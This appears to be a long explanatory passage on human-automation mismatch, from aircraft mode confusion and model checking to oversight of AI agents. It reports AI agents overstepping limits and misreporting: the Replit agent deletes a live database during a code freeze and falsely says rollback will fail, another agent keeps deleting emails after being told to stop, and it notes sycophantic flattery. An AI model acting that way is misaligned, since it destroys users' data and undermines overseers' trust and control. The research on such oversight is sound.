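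Ford could easily have disclosed BlueCruise's 65-mile-an-hour limit in the manual, or on the dashboard each time a driver passed that speed. A driver who knew of the limit might have looked up more often. But watching a system that nearly always works is hard even for a driver who knows its limits, and the San Antonio driver ignored a duty stated in the manual. None of the six new recommendations in the NTSB report is for driver training. They include an eye-monitoring system that adds up short distractions over time, and a requirement that emergency braking stay on whenever BlueCruise is in use.

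Airlines could not train MAX pilots to handle MCAS until Boeing disclosed the function, which it had left out of the manual. The Ethiopian crash then showed that pilots needed simulator practice as well as knowledge of which switches to use, because the crew also had to control the aircraft's speed while several misleading warnings were active. Even a well-trained crew would have depended on a function that one bad sensor could set off repeatedly. Before the FAA let the MAX fly passengers again, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, to act only once for each high reading, and never to push harder than a pilot could counter with the control column. The FAA also required simulator training for MAX pilots.

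## How can a mismatch be found and designed out before it does harm?

An analyst could have found the mismatch on paper by comparing what MCAS did with what pilots of earlier 737s expected when they pulled back the control column.

Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, shows how a computer can make this kind of comparison. The analyst describes the system as a *state machine*, a list of its possible states and the rules by which events move it from one to another. A second state machine represents the operator's mental model. In a technique called *model checking*, a program runs both on the same inputs and searches every combination of states they can reach. If the operator's prediction is wrong in any of them, the program prints the sequence of events that led there.

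### A pump with one button

A hypothetical pump can be OFF, ON-MANUAL or ON-TIMED. It has one button and one lamp, which is lit in both ON states. Pressing the button when the pump is OFF starts it in ON-MANUAL, and pressing again stops it. If the pump is OFF in the morning, a clock starts it in ON-TIMED and stops it an hour later. Pressing the button during ON-TIMED only cancels the timer, so the pump keeps running in ON-MANUAL.

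The operator's model has only two states, stopped and running. She believes a press always stops a running pump and starts a stopped one. She looks at the lamp before each press, so she knows whether the pump is running but not which ON state it is in. Three pump states and two beliefs make six joint states.

| Pump | Operator believes | Possible when she presses? | She expects a press to | A press actually |
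|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFF | Stopped | Yes | Start the pump | Starts it |
| ON-MANUAL | Running | Yes | Stop the pump | Stops it |
| ON-TIMED | Running | Yes | Stop the pump | Cancels the timer, and the pump keeps running |
| OFF | Running | No, the lamp is dark | – | – |
| ON-MANUAL | Stopped | No, the lamp is lit | – | – |
| ON-TIMED | Stopped | No, the lamp is lit | – | – |

The operator's prediction fails in ON-TIMED. The failure takes at least two steps: the clock starts the pump, and then she presses the button.

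The result is worse than if the button had done nothing, because the pump would then have stopped by itself within the hour. If she now walks away without checking the lamp, the pump will run until somebody notices. If she does check, she can stop the pump with a second press, but she may conclude that the button is unreliable and start pressing it twice every time. In ON-MANUAL, that would stop the pump and start it again.

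Suppose the designer adds a second lamp that is lit only in ON-TIMED. Each pump state then has its own lamp pattern. Once the operator knows that two lit lamps mean the first press cancels the timer and the second stops the pump, her model has three states and she predicts every press correctly. If nobody tells her what the new lamp means, she keeps the old model and makes the same mistake.

The designer could instead change the pump so that a press in ON-TIMED stops it. The operator's original belief would then be correct, and one lamp would be enough. Switching from timed to manual running would take two presses and a brief stop, which may be a minor inconvenience.

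Degani and Heymann, in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002), ask whether an interface gives operators enough information to do a specified task without ambiguity. A display can leave out the difference between two states if the operator's task never depends on it. One lamp is enough for a caretaker who only has to report whether the pump is running, but someone who has to stop the pump must also be able to tell ON-MANUAL from ON-TIMED, which look the same but respond differently to a press. Rushby cites Degani and Heymann's work on an autopilot as a real case in which operators could not accurately predict the results of some of their actions.

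### The MD-88 that climbed past its altitude

Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators of the DC-9 and MD-88 airliners. On the MD-88, a *pitch mode* determines how the aircraft climbs, for instance at a set rate or airspeed. A separate function, *altitude capture*, when armed, makes the aircraft level off at a chosen altitude. As the aircraft approaches that altitude, the autopilot switches by itself to a pitch mode for levelling off and disarms altitude capture.

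One captain, cleared to climb to 5,000 feet, set that altitude, which armed the autopilot to capture it, or level off there. He chose a climb rate of about 2,000 feet a minute, then switched to a different climb mode at 4,000 feet. Three seconds later the autopilot began to level off and disarmed the capture. A tenth of a second after that, he turned a wheel to select a climb of about 4,000 feet a minute. This took the autopilot out of its levelling-off mode, and with the capture disarmed, nothing was set to stop the climb. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," he said as the aircraft passed that altitude. It levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

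The capture had armed, so he was also wrong about the cause. The only sign that the aircraft was now free to climb without limit was that the letters "ALT" had disappeared from a small window.

Rushby reduced the autopilot to two facts, which of four pitch modes was active and whether the capture was armed. He left out all speeds and altitudes and kept only the events of nearing the chosen altitude and reaching it. His imagined pilot believes that an armed capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot cancels it. The pilot's model matches the autopilot's if the pilot expects to level off when, and only when, the capture is armed or the levelling-off mode is active.

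A search program called Murφ found a disagreement in about a quarter of a second on a late-1990s computer. It arose from the same sequence the captain had followed, which was to arm the capture, come near the altitude and select a rate of climb. Rushby then tried a series of repairs and reran the search after each.

| Design | Sequence that causes a surprise | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Arm the capture, come near the altitude, select a rate of climb | The pilot expects to level off, but the aircraft keeps climbing |
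| The capture stays armed until the aircraft is holding an altitude | Arm the capture, then press "altitude hold" | This disarms the capture, but the pilot thinks it is still armed |
| "Altitude hold" no longer disarms the capture | Arm the capture, come near the altitude, press the capture button again | The pilot thinks the capture is cancelled, but the aircraft still levels off |
| The capture button does nothing while the aircraft is levelling off | None found | – |

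Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer, who proposed the first repair, had found the original problem by hand, using a list of design features that tend to confuse operators, such as mode changes that nobody commands. They warned that their repair might have unwanted effects but did not report the problem with "altitude hold", which the program found at once. Fixing one surprise can easily create another, so the method's greatest practical advantage is probably that it can repeat the whole search in under a second.

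The success of the final design depends on the questionable assumption that pilots already know the capture button does nothing during levelling off. Rushby's rule blocks the button in both the autopilot and the pilot's mental model, but a real pilot who pressed it to cancel the levelling-off could still be surprised.

Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that could reverse the pilot's belief about the capture at any moment. The search then found many errors. He next added to the model a light that showed whether the capture was armed, and had the pilot check it before every action. After that, the pilot's expectations were correct after each action, even if they had been wrong in between. As with the pump's second lamp, this remedy only works for someone who looks at the light and knows what it means.

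### What the search can miss

Rushby's search tries every possible sequence, but it represents the pilot with a single variable. A test pilot in a simulator behaves more like an airline pilot but can try only a small fraction of the sequences. Rushby recommends using the search in addition to tests with people. He says he did not know whether his description of the MD-88 autopilot matched the real one, since he wanted only to explain the method.

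Rushby thought that specialists could suggest plausible mental models for operators from training materials, and did not try to discover what any particular pilot believed. This is reasonable for finding confusing designs, but operators may hold wrong beliefs that no specialist thinks of, like the false rules some people invented for Kieras and Bovair's phaser panel. A search also can't find problems caused by distraction, or by failing to recall the right model in time, unless the analyst builds these causes into it.

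The method has other uses when one group's beliefs are fairly well known. Rushby suggests checking a mental model suited to one aircraft, such as the Airbus A320, against another aircraft, such as the A340, to find what pilots changing types most need to learn. The Navy could have done the same for the sailors on the *John S. McCain* who had come from a cruiser with different steering. Rushby also suggests checking an instruction manual against the system it describes.

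The number of states is another limit. The repaired autopilot had seven reachable states, but every independent two-way setting doubles the number of combinations, so 25 settings allow more than 33 million. Rushby says programs routinely search tens of millions of states. But a quantity such as altitude can take so many values that the analyst must reduce it to something like "near" or "not near", and may lose detail that matters. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu's *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* describes such proofs as applying to an "appropriately scaled model" of a system. The proofs do not cover behaviour that the analyst left out of the model.

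Some researchers have tried to model more of the situation. *Formally verifying human–automation interaction as part of a system model* (Bolton and Bass, 2010) uses separate models of the operator's mission, the operator's behaviour, the interface, the automation and the surroundings. These models cover more sources of failure, but each one adds combinations to search. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines model checking with a simulation of pilots and automation acting over time.

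Mismatches are harder to find in systems that learn from data. An engineer can write down what the pump does after each press because somebody designed those rules. The behaviour of an image classifier or a language model depends on a huge number of learned values, and nobody has a short list of rules that describes it. An analyst can still check the ordinary software around the model, such as what the "stop" button does in each mode. But developers have to try the model itself on examples to learn how it will respond, so they can't check every case, as they could with the pump.

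### Freezing a simulation to ask what happens next

Researchers can also test real operators' predictions. The engineer Mica Endsley developed a method for measuring situation awareness in which an operator works in a simulator until the researcher freezes it without warning and blanks the screens. The operator then answers questions about what was happening, what it meant and what would happen next. The researcher compares the answers with the simulator's records, and the simulation resumes.

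Blanking the screens tests whether operators have taken in the information. A researcher can test whether they can interpret the display by leaving it visible and asking, for instance, "What will happen if you press the button now?" If an operator answers wrongly while looking at the pump's lamp, either the display is ambiguous or she doesn't know what it means.

In a team, each member needs questions suited to their job. The National Academies committee points out that it isn't enough for one member to have a piece of information if the person who needs it doesn't. The committee considers objective measures of situation awareness well developed, but shared mental models hard to measure objectively. It also cites a review by Endsley that found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. That count doesn't show how many studies found no connection, and skilled operators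 may notice more but perform better for other reasons.

Freezing a simulation at random moments can hide a mismatch. Suppose the pump spends 90 per cent of its running time in ON-MANUAL, and a researcher freezes the simulation at 20 random moments while the pump is running. On average, 18 of these fall in ON-MANUAL, where the operator's two-state model gives the right answer. The operator scores 90 per cent and appears to understand the pump, although she is wrong every time it is in ON-TIMED. The researcher would learn more by using a state search to find where a plausible operator would go wrong, then freezing the simulation there.

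The questions can also affect the result, because an operator who has answered one about the timer will probably watch the timer more closely afterward. And a correct answer in a quiet moment doesn't guarantee that someone will use the knowledge under pressure, as Sarter and Woods found with the autothrottle.

### Showing the next action and letting people change it

Once an analyst has found a mismatch, the designer can address it by showing the operator what the system will do, since displaying the mode more clearly may not be enough. Pilots often missed mode changes even with Boeing's green box, and an operator who reads a mode label must still work out what follows from it. A small screen beside the pump's button could instead read "press to cancel timer" in one mode and "press to stop" in the other.

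*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) sets out three requirements for people and machines that depend on each other. *Observability* means each makes the relevant parts of its status and its knowledge of the task and surroundings visible to the other. *Predictability* means each acts predictably enough for the other to rely on it when planning. *Directability* means each can direct the other's behaviour and accept direction. For the person, the first two mainly help with the gulf of evaluation and the third with the gulf of execution.

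The researchers used these requirements in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Operators remotely controlled a simulated humanoid robot, with a communication delay of at least half a second. In one task, the robot had to pick up a hose, attach it to a tap and turn a valve.

The team first tried to automate grasping and lifting the hose by recording a successful sequence of movements and playing it back. This often failed, because the robot couldn't position its hand reliably or tell whether it had grasped the hose, and the operator had no chance to check. The team then played the sequence one step at a time and displayed each movement before the robot made it. The operator could now spot a bad grasp in advance, but the only remedy was to abandon the sequence and record a new one. In the final version, the operator could also change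 a step, repeat it or skip it.

The operator used an average of ten of these sequences in each of the competition's five hose runs. Only half of them ran without intervention, and the operator made about nine pauses and seven corrections per run. Eight of the 50 sequences still failed, but the team recovered every time.

The interface also showed the operator the robot's estimate of where things were. The operator placed a drawing of the hose over the robot's camera picture, and if the robot's estimate of its position drifted, the drawing moved away from the real hose. The operator corrected the estimate by dragging the drawing back. To move an arm, the operator first positioned a virtual one, which was green if the robot could reach that position and red if it couldn't. Operators gave 99 per cent of arm commands through this virtual arm. They gave the rest by controlling individual joints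 directly, and without that option the team would have failed three of the five runs. A designer who looked only at how often people used each control might have removed the joint control.

The team won with 52 points, against 39 for the runner-up. This is encouraging but weak evidence for the three requirements, because the teams also differed in their walking software, their operators and much else. The changes to the hose sequence are more informative, since the same team could see what each version still prevented the operator from doing. But these changes weren't a controlled comparison either, and the researchers were evaluating their own method.

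Johnson and colleagues want designers to make visible and adjustable only what the person and machine need for the particular ways they rely on each other, since too much information can be as bad as too little. They also want designers to check after each change whether it has created a new need. They give the example of a blind person with a guide dog, who no longer has to see the way but now has to direct the dog.

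### Do explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes?

The pump's designer can show what the next press will do because the rules are known. When an AI recommends a diagnosis, nobody can show in advance whether it will be right, so designers have often shown the AI's reasons instead, hoping that a person who sees a bad reason will reject the recommendation.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines *over-reliance* as accepting incorrect advice and *under-reliance* as rejecting correct advice. *Appropriate reliance* requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. An explanation that makes people accept more of both reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance.

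Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found roughly this pattern in a controlled study. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, at 84 per cent on the reviews and 65 per cent on the logic questions. Everyone with AI help saw its recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the words that most influenced its judgement of a review.

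On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time. With the AI's recommendation and confidence, they were right 89 per cent of the time, better than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations, in the form of highlights for the recommended answer, gave 88 per cent, which was not a significant change. But the explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

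The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw its explanation did about 5 per cent better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on book reviews were mostly easy to spot, so participants may have learned to rely on it less.

They also tried showing the case for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those examples, as intended, but those who doubted its recommendation still had to find the right answer, and team accuracy did not improve significantly.

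Many earlier studies found that explanations helped, but Bansal and colleagues point out that the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study on detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 51 per cent, the AI 87 per cent and the two together about 75 per cent. If an explanation merely persuades people to agree more often with such an AI, their scores will rise even though they are no better at noticing its errors.

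Explanations of this kind are also less direct than the pump's second lamp, which is wired to the timer. The highlights in the main study came from LIME, a method that estimates after the fact which words mattered to the AI's answer. In an earlier trial with a simpler AI, participants were confused when the explanations did not seem to match the AI's behaviour.

Later work suggests that explanations can reduce over-reliance if they make advice easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the likely benefit. If reading an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will accept the answer unchecked. They tested this in five experiments (731 participants in total) in which a simulated AI helped people find the exit of a maze. On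 easy mazes, explanations made no difference to over-reliance, but on harder ones they reduced it, especially when they were easier to understand. People also relied less on wrong answers when the researchers paid more for accuracy.

These results fit Bansal's logic questions, where checking a written argument may be nearly as hard as answering the question. They may not apply to advice that nobody can check quickly. A person can confirm that a route leads out of a maze, but often has no similar way to test a medical prognosis.

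Other evidence is mixed. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of people evaluating feedback from tutors, cites earlier work in which explanations of causes helped people recognise when an AI was unreliable. It also reports that people are more likely to question an AI's decision when its visual and written explanations conflict. Misleading explanations that agree with each other can make people less likely to question it.

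*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested written explanations with an AI that drew on more than one kind of input. The explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each kind of input. But people were no better at rejecting wrong advice. They overrode it 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them.

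## What happens to the two gulfs when the machine is a language model?

The oven's owner couldn't work out which key set the clock. Suppose the oven took typed requests through a *language model*, a program that has learned from a huge amount of text how to respond to what a person writes. The owner could type "put the clock back an hour" instead of looking for the right key. That removes most of the articulatory distance, because the owner already knows the words. Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues argue in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (2024) that a language model takes over two of Norman's stages, specifying the action and executing it, but people still have to form the intention.

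Designers had mostly taken that stage for granted. A conventional program has a fixed set of commands, and people can read through the menus to learn what they can ask for, but an empty text box doesn't show them the options. An owner who types "make a good dinner" has given the oven a goal without specifying what to cook, for whom or by when. Evaluation may also become harder, because the same request can produce different results and often no single result is correct.

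### The gulf of envisioning

Subramonyam and colleagues call this new difficulty the *gulf of envisioning*. It is the distance between a person's first intentions and a *prompt* (the text they give the model) that gets a good result because it anticipates what the model can do. They divide the gulf into three gaps. One of their examples, a toast for a retiring friend called Taylor, can illustrate all three.

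The *capability gap* is not knowing how to set up the task so that the model can do it. Writing a good toast requires deciding which stories to tell, in what order, and what to leave out. People who write their own make these decisions as they go, but people who delegate the toast have to make them in advance, without the reminders that come from doing the work, or leave them to the model.

The *instruction gap* is the gap between knowing what one wants and wording a prompt that produces it. The friend may ask for something "funny", meaning affectionate teasing, and get a string of golf puns. Subramonyam and colleagues note that small differences in wording that a person would barely notice can considerably change a model's output.

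The *intentionality gap* appears when a friend who typed only "Write a toast for Taylor" gets back a fluent, complete speech without ever having decided what it should be about. The friend has no standard to judge the speech by, and a clearer display can't supply one. This differs from Norman's gulf of evaluation because the friend can read and understand every word.

Asking for another version helps, but it takes time, and people tend to fixate on the first solution they see. The friend may spend half an hour improving the golf jokes when a story about Taylor's first week at work would have made a better speech. Planning before prompting avoids this, though it isn't worth the effort if any decent toast will do. Subramonyam and colleagues suggest that software could prompt the person too, for instance by asking who the audience is.

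Their argument draws on theories of writing and problem-solving and on an analysis of existing products. It doesn't measure the gaps, and a dull toast could result from any of them. The idea has still caught on. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe Norman's two gulfs as persistent problems for everything from door handles to the newest technology in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, and add the gulf of envisioning as a new challenge specific to language models. They see two ways to narrow the gulf of envisioning. Interfaces can help people say what they want, and models can learn more about the people using them. These resemble the two ways of bridging the older gulfs, with the roles partly reversed.

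*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) found all three gulfs useful for sorting the complaints of eight people who tried an AI system that edits spreadsheets. Some could see which values had changed but not the logic behind them, which is a problem of evaluation. Five hesitated to correct a step because they couldn't predict how that would affect later steps, which the paper classes as a problem of execution. Three had trouble stating their constraints at the start, and all eight wanted a "second pair of eyes" to suggest what to question. Neither of Norman's gulfs covers these last two problems well.

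### Can people predict what a model will get right?

To choose what to ask for, a person needs some idea of what the model can do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines how people form that idea. Participants saw how one question had been answered and judged what this implied about the answer to a different question. Across about 19,000 such judgements on 79 kinds of task, people generalised in consistent ways. For example, someone who sees a correct answer to a hard algebra problem will reasonably expect correct arithmetic.

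That inference works for people because they learn arithmetic first, but a language model's abilities needn't follow the same order. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. People are cautious with a weak model because it fails often, but a strong model's successes lead them to trust it on questions it gets wrong.

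*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) examined how well people judge whether an answer they have been shown is correct. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is consistent with the earlier result but doesn't replicate it, because judging an answer is a different task from predicting one.

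*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people completing short programming tasks with a coding *agent*, an AI system that carries out many steps with tools. The researchers planted defects in some of the agent's code. "Silent" defects passed the automatic checks, so participants could find them only by reading the code or running their own tests. Participants had been told that the checks covered only basic functions, but they still left 43 of 71 silent defects unresolved. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

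People who said they knew the programming language well caught more defects, but people with more experience of AI agents did not. Most people who use agents regularly have presumably seen many outputs that looked fine, and unless something later breaks, they don't learn which were wrong. The listeners who used Kulesza's radio service for several days had the same problem.

A visible failure seemed to sharpen people's attention, though perhaps not for long. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is weak evidence. The chat format may also make it harder to decide how far to trust a model's answers. Ziems and colleagues cite research suggesting that a single conversation hides how much those answers vary.

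### Published rules for model behaviour

Some developers publish documents that state how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Anyone can read these documents, so they are part of the system image, as an oven's manual is.

Published documents about how a model should behave can help users make some predictions. The Model Spec, for instance, ranks OpenAI's own rules above the instructions of a business that builds a product on the model, and those above the user's. A customer who knows this can predict that a shop's assistant may refuse to discuss anything except the shop's goods, and that rephrasing the question probably won't change its answer. But the shop's instructions are usually hidden, so the customer knows whose rules take priority but not what most of them are. The document also says little about competence, so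 although it can explain why a model declines to give tax advice, users can't tell from it whether the model will add up the tax correctly.

More basically, an oven manual describes what the designer built, such as a timer that cuts the heat, whereas these documents describe behaviour that the developer aims for in training and may not achieve. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, although sycophancy was already against the Model Spec. A user who had relied on the document would have predicted the wrong behaviour. The document did let users identify the flattery as a fault instead of a design choice, which helps them hold the developer to account.

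Researchers could test whether such documents improve predictions by adapting the phaser experiment. They would give one group the relevant passages and another group none, then ask both what the model will do with a set of unfamiliar requests. They would also need to report results for questions about what the model will agree to do separately from those about what it can do.

### Checking what an agent did

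When a model writes a toast, the user can at least read all of it, but an agent may visit twenty websites and return one number. To let people check the work, many agents display a *trace*, a record of their steps, often with screenshots and a stated reason for each action. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors using traces from Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company.

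In the first study, people gave the agent three tasks and could watch it, correct it or take over at any time. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In the most common error, which happened six times, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three people noticed. Participants found the agent's trace long and repetitive, and several checked it only if the final answer looked odd.

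The second study compared three shorter displays of finished work.

| Display | Share of all answers judged correctly | Share of wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 57% | 39% |
| Written summary with links to evidence | 63% | 52% |
| List of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions | 77% | 65% |

Each display came with its own tasks, so some of these differences may reflect easier questions. The participants' comments are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A flowchart can show that the agent opened the right page, but a person can approve of that step without noticing that the agent misread the page.

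The researchers then built a display around the list of requirements and assumptions, linked each item to the matching part of the trace, and compared the display with the original interface. People took about 230 seconds on average to identify a wrong answer with the new display and 271 with the old. Overall accuracy was 77 per cent with the new display and 73 with the old, a difference of two answers in 48. The reported averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the small gain came entirely from no longer rejecting correct ones. Their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7 with the new display.

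With so few people, these estimates are imprecise, and the saving in time could be due to chance. The rise in confidence, however, plausibly came from the new display presenting an unreliable report more clearly, which made it easier to believe. The researchers wrote the display's notes by hand but followed the agent's own account, so if the trace falsely recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick beside that requirement.

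People can also be involved while the work is under way. Sabouri and colleagues built a spreadsheet agent called Pista that pauses after each significant step, explains it, shows the formula and lets the user change it. Sixteen people used both Pista and a version without these features. Afterwards they explained what the agent had done, and the researchers counted the steps, mechanisms, formulas, errors and specific cells in each explanation. The average was 4.4 with Pista and 2.9 with the other version.

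People also felt more in control with Pista, but they completed about half of the required subtasks with either version (0.53 and 0.50). Their richer explanations are therefore weak evidence of better oversight. Pista had just described every step to them, so some may have been repeating what they had read. One participant trusted Pista enough to feel less need to check thoroughly, which is a benefit only if the trust is justified.

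### Deciding what an agent may do

Many agents also ask permission before certain actions, such as deleting a file. This should help with both gulfs, since the request shows the next action and lets the person stop it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they answer these requests, then surveyed 115 more.

Of the 115 survey respondents, 73.0 per cent believed they fully understood how their agents behaved, yet 62.6 per cent doubted actions that agents claimed to be taking. At least 41 people must have reported both. The interviews suggest this is possible because people felt they understood what they could see, such as changes to files, but were much less sure about what happened out of sight. One interviewee had approved an action, and the agent did something different from what they expected.

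Just under half of those asked about permission requests said they read them carefully. A third said they skimmed them, and a fifth approved them by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. People may be reluctant to admit carelessness, so the true figures could be worse. Most said they took more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. That is sensible if the request makes the danger clear, but a command that looks routine can have destructive effects.

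People who tire of repeated requests for approval could set rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model decided which actions needed approval. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

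The group with rules stopped about 40 per cent of unrequested actions, compared with 60 per cent for people who decided every case and 54 per cent for those with the AI reviewer. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then usually approved the action. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, users had approved 133. Yan's study doesn't explain why they approved more often than the others. Part of the group also joined after random assignment had ended.

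Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes. Everyone in the rules group who was asked let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. Nobody had requested the call, but many travellers would welcome it. Yan counted any action outside the assigned task as overreach, whatever the user preferred. Approving access to private messages is harder to explain this way, though no real messages were at stake.

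### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software businesses, was building an application with an agent made by Replit and posting publicly about the work as he went. He declared a *code freeze*, a period in which nobody changes the software, and told the agent to do nothing more without his permission. During the freeze, the agent ran a command that deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

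Lemkin believed his instruction had put the system into a state where it would make no changes. Programmers use "freeze" in that sense, and on many teams software enforces it by rejecting new changes. In Replit's product at the time, the instruction was only text in the conversation. It could influence what the agent did next, but the agent was still able to make changes. This resembles mode confusion, except that Lemkin thought he had selected a mode that did not exist.

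A control panel would have made that mistake less likely. A person who looks for a "freeze" switch and can't find one learns that the machine has no such function. A language model accepts a request to "freeze" and may reply as though the function exists. Plain language thus hides limits that buttons would partly reveal.

The agent could also access far more than the task required. Replit had not separated the development database from the live one, so a command issued while building the application could destroy real records.

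When Lemkin asked about recovering the data, the agent told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, wouldn't work. He tried it anyway, and it worked. The agent had also generated a confession that it had "panicked" on seeing empty results from the database, but a language model can produce a plausible account of an action whether or not the account matches what caused it. Lemkin's main source of information about the agent was the agent itself, but he found out that the data was recoverable by using a control that didn't depend on what the agent told him.

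Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began separating development databases from live ones, and said it was working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without risking their code. This account rests on Lemkin's posts and Masad's reply, so it is less certain than the findings of an accident inquiry. Yan describes a similar case, in which a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop.

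### Will more capable models close the gulfs?

Better models should narrow some of these gaps without help from designers. A model that copes with vague or clumsy wording reduces the instruction gap, and Ziems and colleagues expect further training to help models interpret incomplete requests. A model that makes fewer mistakes also leaves fewer for people to miss. Grunde-McLaughlin's first participants used a much weaker agent than those now available, and a current one might well find the child's ticket price.

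The aquarium task also contained ambiguities that a more skilled model couldn't resolve alone. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three people who noticed disagreed about whether to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. Washington residents paid less, and the agent usually treated the family as non-residents. The user would have to specify both where the family lived and which price to use. Participants wanted more clarifying questions, but somebody has to decide which ones are worth an interruption. Some people also changed their minds after seeing the result. A model can't infer an intention that the user hasn't formed yet, so the intentionality gap is likely to remain.

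In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) go further, arguing that oversight becomes harder as systems improve. A person once had to check a single prediction, then a long piece of text, and now a sequence of actions that may run faster than anyone can read. Agents can also misreport what they have done. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which training models to reason better made them more likely to make up tools or misuse real ones. Bainbridge's point about fading skills also applies.

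The argument in this position paper shows that each task becomes harder to check, but not that the overall risk rises. If an agent's error rate falls from one task in ten to one in a thousand, a user who checks nothing is much safer, provided they give it the same tasks. They probably won't, because people hand over longer and more consequential work as their confidence grows. Vafa's results suggest that this confidence may spread to tasks where the model is weak.

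Ziems and colleagues conclude that neither better models nor better interfaces will solve the problem alone, and the Replit case supports this. A more capable agent might have respected the freeze, but Lemkin would still have had to rely on the agent's claim that a freeze was in force. A separate database would have protected his records even from a bad agent.

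## How well do people understand work they have delegated to AI?

A separate database limits the damage a coding agent can do, but somebody still has to repair and extend the software it wrote. Programmers who write their own software learn much of what they need for this as they write it. To make a website refuse late bookings, for example, a programmer has to find where the site handles bookings, decide what counts as late, and fix the first version when it rejects a booking it should accept. By the end she knows where the rule is, what it depends on and one way it can fail. If she asks an agent to write the rule instead, she can read and approve the result without doing any of that work.

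Handing over mental work in this way is a form of *cognitive offloading*, like writing an appointment in a calendar instead of remembering it. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) describes three earlier experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, each with 172 participants. Offloading improved performance on the immediate task but worsened it on a later, unexpected memory test. The loss almost disappeared when people knew about the test but had to offload anyway. Those who didn't expect the test had apparently forgotten more because they weren't trying to remember.

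### Technical, cognitive and intent debt

The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor of debt in 1992 to describe releasing immature code, which saves time at first but slows down later work. Programmers call this *technical debt*. *Cognitive debt* is the accumulated gap between how well people understand a software system and how well they need to understand it to work on it.

Margaret-Anne Storey, a software engineering researcher, treats cognitive debt as a team's loss of shared understanding. She adds *intent debt*, the lack of a record of what the software is for and why it works as it does. Suppose the website refuses bookings after nine in the evening. If programmers copied that rule into five files, they have technical debt, because every change to it takes five edits. If nobody on the team knows how the rule works, they have cognitive debt. If nobody recorded why the limit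 is nine, they have intent debt, and neither a new colleague nor an agent can tell whether it is safe to remove the limit.

The debts often occur together. *Comprehension Debt* (Osmani, 2026) retells Storey's example of a student team that by week seven could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. Nobody on the team could explain the reasons for the design or how its parts were supposed to work together.

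Osmani, a software engineer, defines *comprehension debt* as the growing gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it anyone understands. He treats it as another name for cognitive debt, but the two definitions differ. A script that nobody understands, and that someone runs once and deletes, adds to comprehension debt but not to cognitive debt, because nobody will have to work on it.

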